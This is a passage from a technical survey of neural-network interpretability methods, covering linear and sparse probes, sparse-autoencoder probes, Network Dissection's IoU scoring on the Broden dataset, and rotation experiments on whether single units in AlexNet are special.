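The method removes whatever the classifiers relied on, including anything that merely correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 tags but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so there they had removed more than they intended. The method also leaves behind anything that a linear classifier can't read. After they removed the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, later layers recovered much of the information, and probes on those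 layers lost only 6 to 13 points. A small effect on the output therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the property.

### Ranking units by their weights in a probe

Researchers can also use a linear probe to search for units, as Agrawal and colleagues did when they ranked AlexNet's units by the size of their weights. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) did the same for a translation network and a language model in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, using probes for properties such as part of speech.

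To make the weights easier to interpret, they added a penalty to the probe's training objective:

λ₁ × (sum of the absolute weights) + λ₂ × (sum of the squared weights)

The first term pushes the weights of unhelpful units towards zero. By itself, it would also tend to keep only one of several similar units, so the second term spreads the weight among them.

In the translation network, a probe using all the units got 93.5% of English part-of-speech tags right. When Dalvi and colleagues set all but the top-ranked 10% of units to zero, accuracy fell to 69.8%. When they kept only the bottom 10%, it fell to 15.8%. This supports the ranking, but the gap shrank when they trained new probes on the same units. The new probes reached 89.1% with the top 10% and 80.6% with the bottom 10%, so much of the information was also present in units that the original probe had hardly used.

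Neither figure is impressive in itself, since giving each word its most common tag is right 91.6% of the time. The individual units are more interesting. The ten words that activated one unit most strongly were nine names of months and "presidential". Dalvi and colleagues found that a couple of units held a quarter of the total weight for months, while nouns and verbs needed several dozen units to reach that share.

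Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object to judging a ranking of units by how well a probe does with the top ones. The result also depends on the quality of the probe, so accuracy can be high with badly chosen units or low with good ones. To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the probe, they paired different probes with different rankings on multilingual BERT, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

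One probe was linear, like Dalvi and colleagues' probe. The other assumed that each unit's activations follow a bell curve, and its ranking was built by repeatedly adding the unit that most improved the probe. Antverg and Belinkov also ranked units without a probe, by how much their average activation differs between labels, such as past and present tense. They then tested both probes with all three rankings, the same rankings in reverse and a random one.

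In almost half of the combinations, every ranking worked better than a random one, and a random one worked better than every reversed ranking. In the rest, one probe did better with random or reversed units than the other did with its own top units. The bell-curve probe often did better than the linear probe on part of speech, where its low selectivity suggests that it was memorising words. It also chose small sets of units well, since with few units the linear probe did better using the bell-curve ranking than using its own.

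Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether BERT uses the top-ranked units. Setting units to zero had little effect, and in the second layer they could usually do this to about 400 of 768 without changing the output. So instead they shifted each chosen unit towards its average for another label:

new activation = old activation + α × (average for the other label − average for the current label)

where α is larger for units with a higher rank. For gender in Spanish, they chose 50 units in the second layer by the difference in averages. Shifting them changed the gender of the predicted word, but not the word itself, in 37% of cases. Setting the same units to zero never did so.

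The ranking by averages usually changed the intended property more often than the two probe-based rankings, and with fewer units. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to find units the network uses. However, the test favours this ranking, because the size of each shift depends on the same difference in averages that determines the rank. Their more general point, that the best units for a probe need not be the ones that matter most in the network, doesn't depend on this comparison.

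### Probes limited to k units

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues limited the probe to at most k non-zero weights, instead of ranking units after training. With k = 1, the probe uses the single unit that best predicts a feature. They tested more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

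Finding the best k units is hard because there are so many combinations. A layer of 2,048 units, as in the smallest model, has about 1.4 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the units whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. For small k, they could then prove that they had found the best set among those units. For larger k, they repeatedly trained a probe and dropped the units with the smallest weights. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

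F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Some features seemed to have a dedicated unit. One unit was active almost only in French text, and another responded to the word "return" only in code written in Go. Setting a French unit to zero in the smallest model increased its prediction error (the loss) on French by 8%, with little effect on other languages. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%. A unit can therefore be a very good detector even if the network hardly depends on it.

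Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers represented phrases like "social security" across several units. Some units looked like detectors for the phrase because they responded to it but rarely to "social" or "security" in other combinations. Tests on much more text showed that each of these units also responded to many unrelated phrases. But the summed activation of three such units was almost always higher for "social security" than for anything else.

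Even with k = 1, a high score can be misleading. On the test set, one unit had an F1 above 0.95 for research paper titles. In the raw data, fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. The test set had too few section titles for those activations to affect the score.

If a probe fails with one unit but succeeds with three, the feature may be distributed across those units, or it may be a combination of other features. For example, a network could represent living female footballers with separate units for "living", "female" and "footballer". The search for units can also miss important ones that duplicate units already selected. Gurnee and colleagues therefore treat sparse probes as a quick way to find candidates for closer study.

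### Ordinary probes and sparse autoencoders

Because some units respond to many unrelated things, researchers have looked for better components. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns thousands of directions without labels and rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. Each direction works like a new unit, called a latent, and ideally represents one concept. If it does, a probe on a few latents should need fewer examples and be less sensitive to label errors.

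Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, using activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used the model's activations directly, including linear probes and small neural networks.

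Picking the best of many autoencoder probes on the test data would have given those probes an unfair advantage, so the researchers chose the best method for each task on separate validation data. They did this with and without the autoencoder probes available, then compared the results on the test data. With plenty of examples, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having these probes available slightly lowered average performance. It didn't improve average performance with few examples or unbalanced classes either. With wrong labels, autoencoder probes showed no advantage in a direct comparison with ordinary linear probes.

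The latents didn't always represent the concept they seemed to. One detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on sentences translated into French.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce such an advantage. When both kinds of probe used just the last token of each text, their autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of the datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to focus on.

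The autoencoders did help the researchers find faults in the data. One latent separated human from AI-written text mainly by responding to punctuation, which worked because the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. An ordinary probe revealed the same difference. But on a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent did better than an ordinary probe on the apparently mislabelled sentences, even though the researchers had selected the latent using the faulty labels.

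Work from 2026 mostly supports the negative result. In real models nobody knows the true concepts, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features. Ordinary linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder, so noisy labels can't fully explain the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats older autoencoders on one benchmark, but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

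*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with baselines in which part of the network kept its random starting weights. When a probe could use five latents, the baselines did only 3% to 8% worse. A successful probe on a few latents is therefore little evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

Some studies report that autoencoder features classify well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that these findings needn't contradict the negative results, since the studies differ in how they select features, combine tokens and choose baselines. An ordinary probe is the better first choice for someone who already has labels for a concept. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

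Single units can also match descriptive rules better than an autoencoder's latents do. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) compares the two in a network trained on health records, using a threshold to turn each unit into an on-or-off feature. The median correlation was 0.751 for the units and 0.699 for the latents. But the on-or-off units left 81% of the variation in the layer's activations unexplained, while the autoencoder left 0.2%.

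## Network Dissection's automatic score and how it differs from the earlier methods

Finding a unit with a probe requires new training for every concept, and naming units by hand is slow. Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection to score every unit against every concept on a long list, without training anything or asking people about each unit. The method treats each unit as a program for outlining one kind of thing in photographs, and compares its outlines with ones that people have drawn.

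### The Broden images

This requires photographs with outlines for a very wide range of concepts. No collection had them all, so Bau and colleagues merged five into one, which they called Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"). According to a slide presentation by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, it contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts of six types:

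| Type | Concepts | Average number of images per concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | street |
| Object | 584 | 491 | flower |
| Part | 234 | 854 | headboard |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | metal |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | swirly |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pink |

(The six types add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one type.)

Objects, parts and materials are labelled pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. For colours, a program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. A pixel can have several labels. For example, one on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored words for position such as "left", and left out 29 words that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. They also dropped any concept with fewer than ten images.

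### From an activation map to a label

1. Run every Broden image x through the trained network and record the activation map of unit k.
2. Find the threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of the unit's values exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image. Bilinear interpolation fills in the new values by averaging the nearest old ones, with more weight for closer ones.
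4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches Tₖ. These pixels form the unit's active region, Mₖ(x).
5. For each concept c, compare the active regions with the labelled regions L_c(x) across the whole data set:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.
7. To score a layer, count how many different concepts its detectors have. Bau and colleagues call this the number of unique detectors, so six lamp units add only one to the total.

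A fifth-layer map in AlexNet has 13 × 13 positions, so Broden yields about 10.7 million values per unit. The top 0.5% is about 53,500 values, or less than one position per image on average. Since each unit has its own threshold, units with large activations have no advantage over units with small ones. Every unit's active region also has about the same total size, even if the unit responds to nothing in particular.

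The formula adds up pixels over all the images before dividing. Suppose a unit's active region and a lamp overlap on 60 pixels in one image and together cover 120. In a second image, which has no lamp, the unit is active on 40 pixels. The average of the two images' IoUs would be (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, but the formula gives 60/(120 + 40) = 0.375. Large lamps therefore affect the score more than small ones, and a false alarm lowers it more when it covers a larger area.

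The sums include only images with at least one label of the same type as the concept. For "swirly", that means images with a texture label, since nobody had checked the others for swirls.

### What the two thresholds imply

An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold. A unit passes if its precision and recall, counted in pixels, are both 8%, or if it has perfect precision and a recall of just over 4%. But a unit whose active region was unrelated to the concept would have an IoU of 0.005 at most, so a detector has to do at least eight times better than chance. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of the networks much the same. Some units score far above the threshold. The slides show a lamp unit with an IoU of 0.12, and the best train unit in a 152-layer ResNet reached 0.293.

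The 0.5% threshold also limits how high the IoU can go. Let p be the share of all pixels that a concept covers, and suppose that p is larger than 0.005. At best, the unit's whole active region lies inside the concept. The overlap is then 0.005 of all pixels and the union is p, so

IoU ≤ 0.005 / p

For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.10. At 12.5% it is 0.04, the cutoff for a detector, so no unit can count as a detector for a concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels. If a concept covers a fraction p of the pixels and p is below 0.005, the IoU is at most p/0.005, because the overlap can't exceed p and the union can't be smaller than the active region. These limits are approximate, because a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5% of the pixels in the images that count for a given concept.

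Colours are close to the limit. The eleven colour names divide all the pixels among them, so a colour covers 9% on average, and at that coverage its IoU can't exceed about 0.055. A colour that covers much more than 9% can't have a detector. This may be one reason the fifth-layer detectors of the scene-trained AlexNet match many objects and textures but, according to the project page of Bau and colleagues, only one colour.

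*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version, varies the share of activations above the threshold from 0.25% to 4%. With looser thresholds, more units matched colours and textures. One unit matched paintings at 0.5% and another matched horses, but both matched "brown" at looser settings. Part of the reason is the limit on IoU, since raising the share from 0.5% to 4% makes the highest possible IoU for a common colour eight times higher. The horse unit also responds most strongly to horses and moderately to brown things in general, so a looser threshold includes more of its responses to brown. The researchers chose the tight threshold because they were interested in the more specific concepts.

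Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, later loosened the threshold to the top 1%, which doubles the highest possible IoU for large concepts, and kept the 4% cut-off. A unit with a modest IoU can still be a good classifier, because it can detect that an image contains an object while marking only part of that object. For example, one unit in a scene-trained VGG-16 had an IoU of only 9.0% for aeroplanes, but its highest activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from all the others with a balanced accuracy (which weights the aeroplanes and everything else equally) of 85.6%.

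### The check against human labels

Bau and colleagues tested Network Dissection's labels on the scene network whose units workers had named for Zhou and colleagues. For each unit, raters on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and answered whether a phrase described most of the patches. The phrases came from both Network Dissection and the earlier workers, in random order, and the raters didn't know which source each phrase came from.

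The comparison covers only units whose human labels had already passed a first check, which leaves 194 in the fifth layer. For these, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, against 91% of the human ones. The results differed by type:

| Type of unit | Units | Human labels accepted | Network Dissection's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
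| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |

The lead for scenes is a single unit. The gap for textures is much larger, with acceptable labels for about nine of 23 units. Textures and colours are also more common in the lower layers, where the automatic labels did worse. Raters accepted 37% of the labels in the first layer and between 54% and 59% in the next three. Bau and colleagues attribute the first-layer result to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of those units well.

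A label can also differ from the human one without being clearly wrong. The workers called one fourth-layer unit "horizontal lines", while Network Dissection matched it to "crosswalk". The human label was the more specific one for the "windows" unit, which Network Dissection matched to a chequered texture, so neither source always gives the simpler description.

The raters saw only the strongest patches, so the 71% doesn't account for examples of a concept that a unit missed. The check also excluded the 62 units without an accepted human label, some of which may have received a convincing-looking concept from Broden.

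### When the right concept is not on the list

Network Dissection can only label units with concepts from Broden. The journal version gives "the corner of a room" as an example of something a unit might detect that isn't on the list. A unit might also detect something narrower than any concept on the list, such as the leg of a wooden stool. That unit's IoU with "chair" would be low, so it might not count as a detector.

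The limited list matters most for networks that have to distinguish things Broden groups together. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues compared labelling methods on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). They used a model that matches images with text to estimate where each label applied, then correlated those estimates with the unit's activation over the whole ImageNet validation set. The average correlation was 0.12 for Network Dissection's labels and 0.24 for the best method that gives each unit a single concept. They suspect that Broden lacks the animal species needed to describe the later units of such a network, and they expect Network Dissection to do better on scene networks and lower layers.

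Newer methods replace the fixed list of concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, kept the IoU but had a segmentation model outline whatever concepts a user types in. They describe each unit with up to three concepts joined by "and", "or" and "and not". For the strongest activations of a scene-trained network, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones, although the two sets of descriptions shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were small, such as "CD player" and "video player". On a network that recognises bird species, descriptions based on human-labelled scenes included "pool table" and "car". Using a list of species, colours and body parts on bird photographs instead raised the IoU for the strongest activations from 0.052 to 0.077. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026),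 in *LINE*, let a language model propose the concepts. An image generator draws five pictures of each proposal. The unit's average activation on these pictures is the score, which the language model uses to make its next proposal. One unit's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, a proposed label beat the starting list of ImageNet categories for only 25% of units, and the score doesn't fall when a unit also responds to other things.

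Methods that write free-form descriptions don't necessarily describe units better than methods that pick concepts from a fixed list. Oikarinen and colleagues also paid people to judge where the labels from five methods applied, for 100 units in each of two networks. The best method, with an average correlation of 0.19, picks concepts from a fixed list. Two methods that use large language models to write the descriptions reached about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because those descriptions are based only on a unit's strongest activations and are too specific, while the best method is designed to fit the whole range of activations.

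### Architectures and training sets

Because the scoring is automatic, Bau and colleagues could apply it to many networks. They compared the last convolutional layers, where most detectors of objects appear. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The journal version adds DenseNet, which ranks second. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet's objects, and training on the set with 365 scene categories produced more than training on the set with 205.

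The slides list the counts for objects alone:

| Network | Trained on | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Scenes | 81 | 40 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| ResNet | Scenes | 774 | 84 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |

For AlexNet, this agrees with Zhou and colleagues' counts from the workers' labels. The ResNet trained on ImageNet has more object detectors than the one trained on scenes, but they cover fewer kinds of object. Many of them are probably for dogs, which *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* lists as the most frequent kind of detector in ImageNet networks. In the scene networks, the most frequent kinds are water for AlexNet and aeroplanes for ResNet.

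The ranking of architectures is harder to interpret because the networks differ in size. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet and 2,048 in ResNet. The scene-trained ResNet detects about twice as many different objects as AlexNet, but with eight times as many units. VGG had the highest ratio of unique detectors to units. The journal version acknowledges that the count may favour large networks.

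To test the effect of width, Bau and colleagues built an AlexNet with 768 units in its fifth layer instead of 256. They also replaced the fully connected layers with an average over each map, which fed directly into the output. The wider network was about half a percentage point less accurate on scenes than the standard one, but it had many more unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Width therefore accounts for some of the differences between networks, but probably not for all of ResNet's lead.

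The training task strongly affected which detectors a network learned, even when the architecture was the same. Bau and colleagues tested AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by restoring colours to greyscale pictures or by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The colouring network, which received only greyscale images as input, had almost no colour detectors. The sound network had some detectors for cars and people's heads, which makes sense because cars and people make noise.

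Four scene-trained AlexNets that started from different random weights all reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors. Other changes affected the detectors more than the accuracy. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, raised accuracy to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of detectors. Removing dropout lowered accuracy to 49.2% and produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. In the standard network, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images.

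Individual units can also change what they detect when a network is retrained. In the journal version, the researchers retrained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes, and 139 of the 256 units in its fifth layer kept their concept. Among the rest, one unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and others changed from dogs to horses or cows. The old and new concepts often had a similar shape, texture or colour.

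### Detectors and the accuracy of a linear classifier

Bau and colleagues also compared their count with how well a linear classifier performs on the same layer. They trained a linear support vector machine on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer. This is a linear classifier, like a probe, but its training is designed to leave a wide margin between the classes. The classifier's task was action40, recognising what people are doing in photographs, which none of the networks had learned.

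Networks with more unique object detectors tended to have higher accuracy. This would make sense if people's actions are easier to recognise from the objects around them, such as a plant or a fishing rod. However, the networks fall into two clear groups, and those trained with labels have both more detectors and higher accuracy than those trained without. This difference could produce the correlation even if the number of detectors made no difference to accuracy within either group.

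The best network on action40, the ResNet trained on ImageNet, is also an exception to the trend, because it has fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet trained on scenes. Bau and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends on both how many concepts a network has and whether they suit the new task. The journal version's results on other image sets fit this explanation, since scene-trained networks did better on sets of scenes and ImageNet networks did better on a set of objects.

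In the journal version, the researchers also combined the two methods to explain single predictions. A unit's contribution to the score for an action is wₙxₙ, where xₙ is the unit's total activation and wₙ is its weight in the classifier. For a photograph that the classifier correctly labelled "gardening", the units with the largest contributions detected people, arms, plates and potted plants. For another gardening photograph, the classifier predicted "cutting vegetables", and one of the top units was a table detector that had responded to the ground. The unit labels let people read the reasons for a prediction from the classifier's weights without changing its answers.

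### Four methods compared

Bau and colleagues credited the scene-network study with using human evaluation to find that single units behave as object detectors. They replaced the human evaluators because visualisations reduce a network to pictures that someone must interpret. In the journal version, they add that human evaluation doesn't scale to networks as large as ResNet.

Network Dissection describes linear probes as a way to analyse how information changes between layers and how it affects the final prediction. It states that its own score measures how closely a layer's single units match human concepts, not how well the layer can tell categories apart. The researchers expected many concepts to be spread over several units, as Agrawal and colleagues and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had found. They still scored single units because they wanted to know how far a network separates its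 concepts, which they called disentanglement.

| | Naming top images | Tests on annotated images | Linear probes | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is scored | One unit, on its strongest images | One unit or a group of units, on all test images | A whole layer | One unit and one concept, over all labelled pixels |
| Is anything trained? | No | Not for the AP of a single unit; box regressors for parts | A classifier for each layer and task | No |
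| Where the labels come from | Workers' own words | Boxes or outlines for 20 classes or 105 parts | Any label attached to the inputs | Broden's 1,197 concepts |
| What counts as success | Most top images fit the name | High AP (above 30% for parts) | Low error on new examples, and lower than on a control | IoU above 0.04 |
| What it misses | Instances of the concept that excite the unit less | Concepts that nobody has annotated | Which units hold the information | Concepts outside Broden or spread over several units; responses below the top 0.5% |

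These methods can disagree about the same activations, as two invented examples with lamps show.

### A detector that misses most lamps

Suppose there are 10,000 image patches of equal size, of which 500 show a lamp. To keep the arithmetic simple, each patch counts as one pixel. The threshold keeps the top 0.5% of a unit's responses, which is 50 patches, and 42 of these show a lamp. Then

precision = 42/50 = 0.84

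recall = 42/500 = 0.084

IoU = 42/(50 + 500 − 42) = 42/508 = 0.083

The unit counts as a lamp detector because its IoU is more than twice the cut-off. Workers who saw its top patches would probably agree, since 84% of those patches show lamps. But the unit fails to respond strongly to 458 of the 500 lamps, or 92%. Most of these misses are due to the threshold. Because lamps cover 5% of the patches, even a perfect unit could reach a recall and an IoU of only 0.10.

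The score doesn't depend on how the unit ranks the other 9,950 patches. If the remaining lamps come next in the ranking, the unit's AP can be as high as 0.96, and a slightly lower threshold would make it an excellent detector. If they come last, its AP can be as low as 0.08, but Network Dissection gives it the same IoU. Later studies criticised detector claims on these grounds, using measures that count misses and false alarms.

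### A concept that a probe reads perfectly and dissection misses

Now suppose that a layer has two units, a and b, whose activations on each patch are

a = B + L

b = B

L is 1 if the patch shows a lamp and 0 if it doesn't. B is something unrelated to lamps, such as the brightness of the patch, and follows a bell curve across patches with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.

A linear probe with a weight of 1 for a and −1 for b computes a − b = L, so it identifies lamps without error. One filter in the next layer could do the same.

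Network Dissection scores each unit separately. Unit a's top 50 patches have activations above about 26, and a lamp adds only 1 to the activation. A patch with a lamp has about a 0.66% chance of exceeding that threshold, compared with 0.49% for a patch without one. About 3 of the top 50 patches therefore show lamps, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. The IoU is about 3/(50 + 500 − 3) = 0.005, far below the 0.04 cutoff. Unit b does no better than chance, so neither unit counts as a lamp detector. People who looked at the top patches would name both units after whatever B represents.

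Testing single units against annotations would fail in the same way, since unit a's AP is barely above the 0.05 that a random ranking gives. Rotating the layer so that one of its axes pointed along a − b would create a perfect lamp unit without adding information. In the scene-trained AlexNet, however, random rotations removed most of the detectors.

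## Rotation experiments on whether single units are special

Bau and colleagues ran these rotations to test a claim in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) that random mixtures of units look just as meaningful as the units themselves. This claim cast doubt on naming single units. If it's true, a lamp unit isn't special, because almost any other combination of the layer's activations would also seem to stand for something.

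### Random directions that look meaningful

Let h(x) be the list of a layer's activations for image x. Researchers usually illustrate a unit with the images that activate it most, and the unit's activation is one entry in h(x). Szegedy and colleagues instead used a weighted sum of the whole list, v·h(x), where v is a list of random weights. For example, if three units have activations 2, 0 and 1 and the weights are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.5, the sum is 1.5. The researchers then collected the images with the highest sums from a set the network hadn't seen in training.

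Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a small convolutional network trained on the MNIST digits and then on AlexNet. For the digits, they printed the top images for four units and four random directions. One unit's images were mostly 2s with a few 6s, and they described the unit as sensitive to a straight diagonal stroke. One random direction's images were also 2s, and they described it as sensitive to a loop at the lower left. For AlexNet, the top photographs for each unit or random direction also seemed to belong together. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. They compared this with word embeddings, where rotating the whole space preserves the relations between words, so a single number in an embedding is unlikely to mean much.

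Zhou and colleagues' study of scene units lacked this comparison, but here the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves. They didn't report how many random directions produced a recognisable theme, or give a score for how good the themes were. They also acknowledged that top images don't explain how the network behaves on other images.

There is a simple reason why a random direction can produce a convincing row. If v has length 1, then for any two images with activations h and h′,

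|v·h − v·h′| ≤ ‖h − h′‖

Images with similar activations therefore get similar scores in every direction. A trained network tends to give similar activations to, for example, two photographs of white dogs, so if one white dog gets the top score, others will probably score nearly as high. The row shows that the layer places similar images near each other, but it is much weaker evidence that the direction itself represents white dogs.

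### Rotating the fifth layer of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with their automatic count of concepts. They set out two hypotheses. If most directions match some concept, rotating the layer should change which concepts appear but not how many. If training instead aligns concepts with individual units, rotation should reduce the number.

Network Dissection applied a random rotation to the 256 fifth-layer units of the scene-trained AlexNet. The rotation was an orthogonal matrix, Q, made by filling a 256 × 256 table with random numbers from a bell curve and adjusting its columns until each had length 1 and all were perpendicular to one another. At every position in the activation maps, the paper replaced the 256 activations h with Qh, then scored the 256 new maps as if they came from ordinary units.

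Each new unit is a random weighted sum of all the old ones. Its 256 squared weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size. If one of the old units detects lamps well, the rotation spreads its signal thinly over all the new units and mixes it with the signals of the other 255 old units.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of 128 turns in separate planes, and they scaled down the angle of every turn by the same factor. The further they turned the layer, the fewer detectors they found.

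*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on 365 scene categories and one on ImageNet. Both networks lost many of their detectors. The scene network lost more, but it also started with more.

The rotation doesn't remove any information. If g is the rest of the network, a network that first undoes the rotation, g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), gives exactly the same outputs from the rotated activations. The researchers also tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated activations. They froze a scene network up to the pooled fifth layer, then reset and retrained the three fully connected layers. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones, compared with 50.3% before retraining.

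The journal version also shows how Szegedy and colleagues could have reached the opposite conclusion. For five concepts, the researchers compared the best unit with the best direction in a rotated layer. The units mostly had higher IoU and more consistent-looking top images. For heads, however, the rotated direction's top images also looked highly consistent. Someone judging only by those images would have called it an equally good head detector, but its IoU over the whole data set was lower than the unit's.

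The 80% is a drop in the number of concepts that pass a cut-off, so it doesn't measure how much the average match worsened. If the best IoU for a concept falls from 0.05 to 0.035, that concept drops out of the count. The comparison is also only with random directions, so it shows that AlexNet's units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures do, but a direction chosen for a particular concept might match that concept even better.

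The units' advantage may come from ReLU and max pooling acting on each unit separately. If one unit carries the lamp signal, a network can use ReLU to discard values below a threshold, but it can't do this directly to a signal spread across several units. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, which reduced the number of detectors in their experiments, makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. They offer this as an intuition and didn't test it separately.

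### Why rotation makes no difference to a linear probe

An orthogonal matrix has the property that QᵀQ = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. So for any probe weights w and activations h,

(Qw)·(Qh) = wᵀQᵀQh = w·h

Every probe on the original layer therefore has a matching probe on the rotated layer that gives the same score to every image. For example, turning two axes by 45° changes the activations (3, 1) into (1.41, 2.83). A probe that uses only the first unit has weights (1, 0), which become (0.71, 0.71). The score is 3 in both cases.

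A linear probe's best possible accuracy is the same before and after rotation, even though the rotated AlexNet has lost four-fifths of its unique detectors. Network Dissection's count depends on the axes. Szegedy and colleagues were right about the space of activations in the sense that a linear classifier can use the same information whichever way the axes point.

Restrictions on the probe can change this. A penalty on the squared weights makes no difference, because rotation leaves their sum at 1 in the example. But the sum of the absolute weights rises from 1 to 1.41, so the penalty Dalvi and colleagues used to favour a few units depends on the axes. The limit of k units in Gurnee and colleagues' sparse probes also depends on them. With k = 1, a probe could use the original lamp unit but not the rotated mixture.

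When a probe summarises each convolutional map by its average, averaging before or after the rotation gives equivalent results. When it uses the maximum instead, the order matters, because different units may reach their maxima at different positions.

### The best unit against the best combination

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained a combination of units for each Broden concept and compared it with the best single unit for that concept, a comparison that random rotation leaves out. They mainly used AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

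They had outlines for 682 concepts. For the single-unit test, they marked the places where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, chose the unit with the highest IoU on training images and scored it on other images. For the combination, they let uₖ be 1 where unit k was above its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and trained weights so that

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₂₅₆u₂₅₆ > 0

at the pixels that belong to the concept.

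They also trained classifiers to tell whether an image contains a concept at all, which let them include scenes and textures, for a total of 1,189 concepts. These classifiers used the average of each unit's map. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single unit:

| Layer | Outlining the concept | Detecting that it is present |
|---|---|---|
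| First | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| Second | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Third | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Fourth | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| Fifth | 75.7 | 88.1 |

A single unit is a combination with one non-zero weight, so we would expect combinations to usually do at least as well as single units. The size of the gains is more informative. For some concepts, the combination improved the IoU by as much as 0.4 or the accuracy by as much as 0.5. Where the combination did worse, there were usually too few examples to train it, or the object was tiny. In fifth-layer classification, it did worse in 133 cases, 103 of which had at most 20 positive training examples.

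However, the outlining test gives combinations an extra advantage. A single unit can be active at only 0.5% of all positions, while a combination can mark every place where any of several units is active. This matters most for colours, which cover a large share of the pixels. Combinations outlined some colours up to four times as well as single units, and performance on colours peaked at 128 units, compared with 16 for objects and 8 for parts and materials. Fong and Vedaldi also calculated each IoU only over images that contain the concept, so false alarms in other images don't count, and the values aren't comparable with Network Dissection's. The classification results don't have these problems and still favour combinations. Accuracy stopped improving at around 50 units for most types of concept and at about 15 for scenes.

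These results are compatible with the rotation experiment. In AlexNet, a unit usually matches some concept better than a random direction does, but for any particular concept, some direction usually matches better than the best unit.

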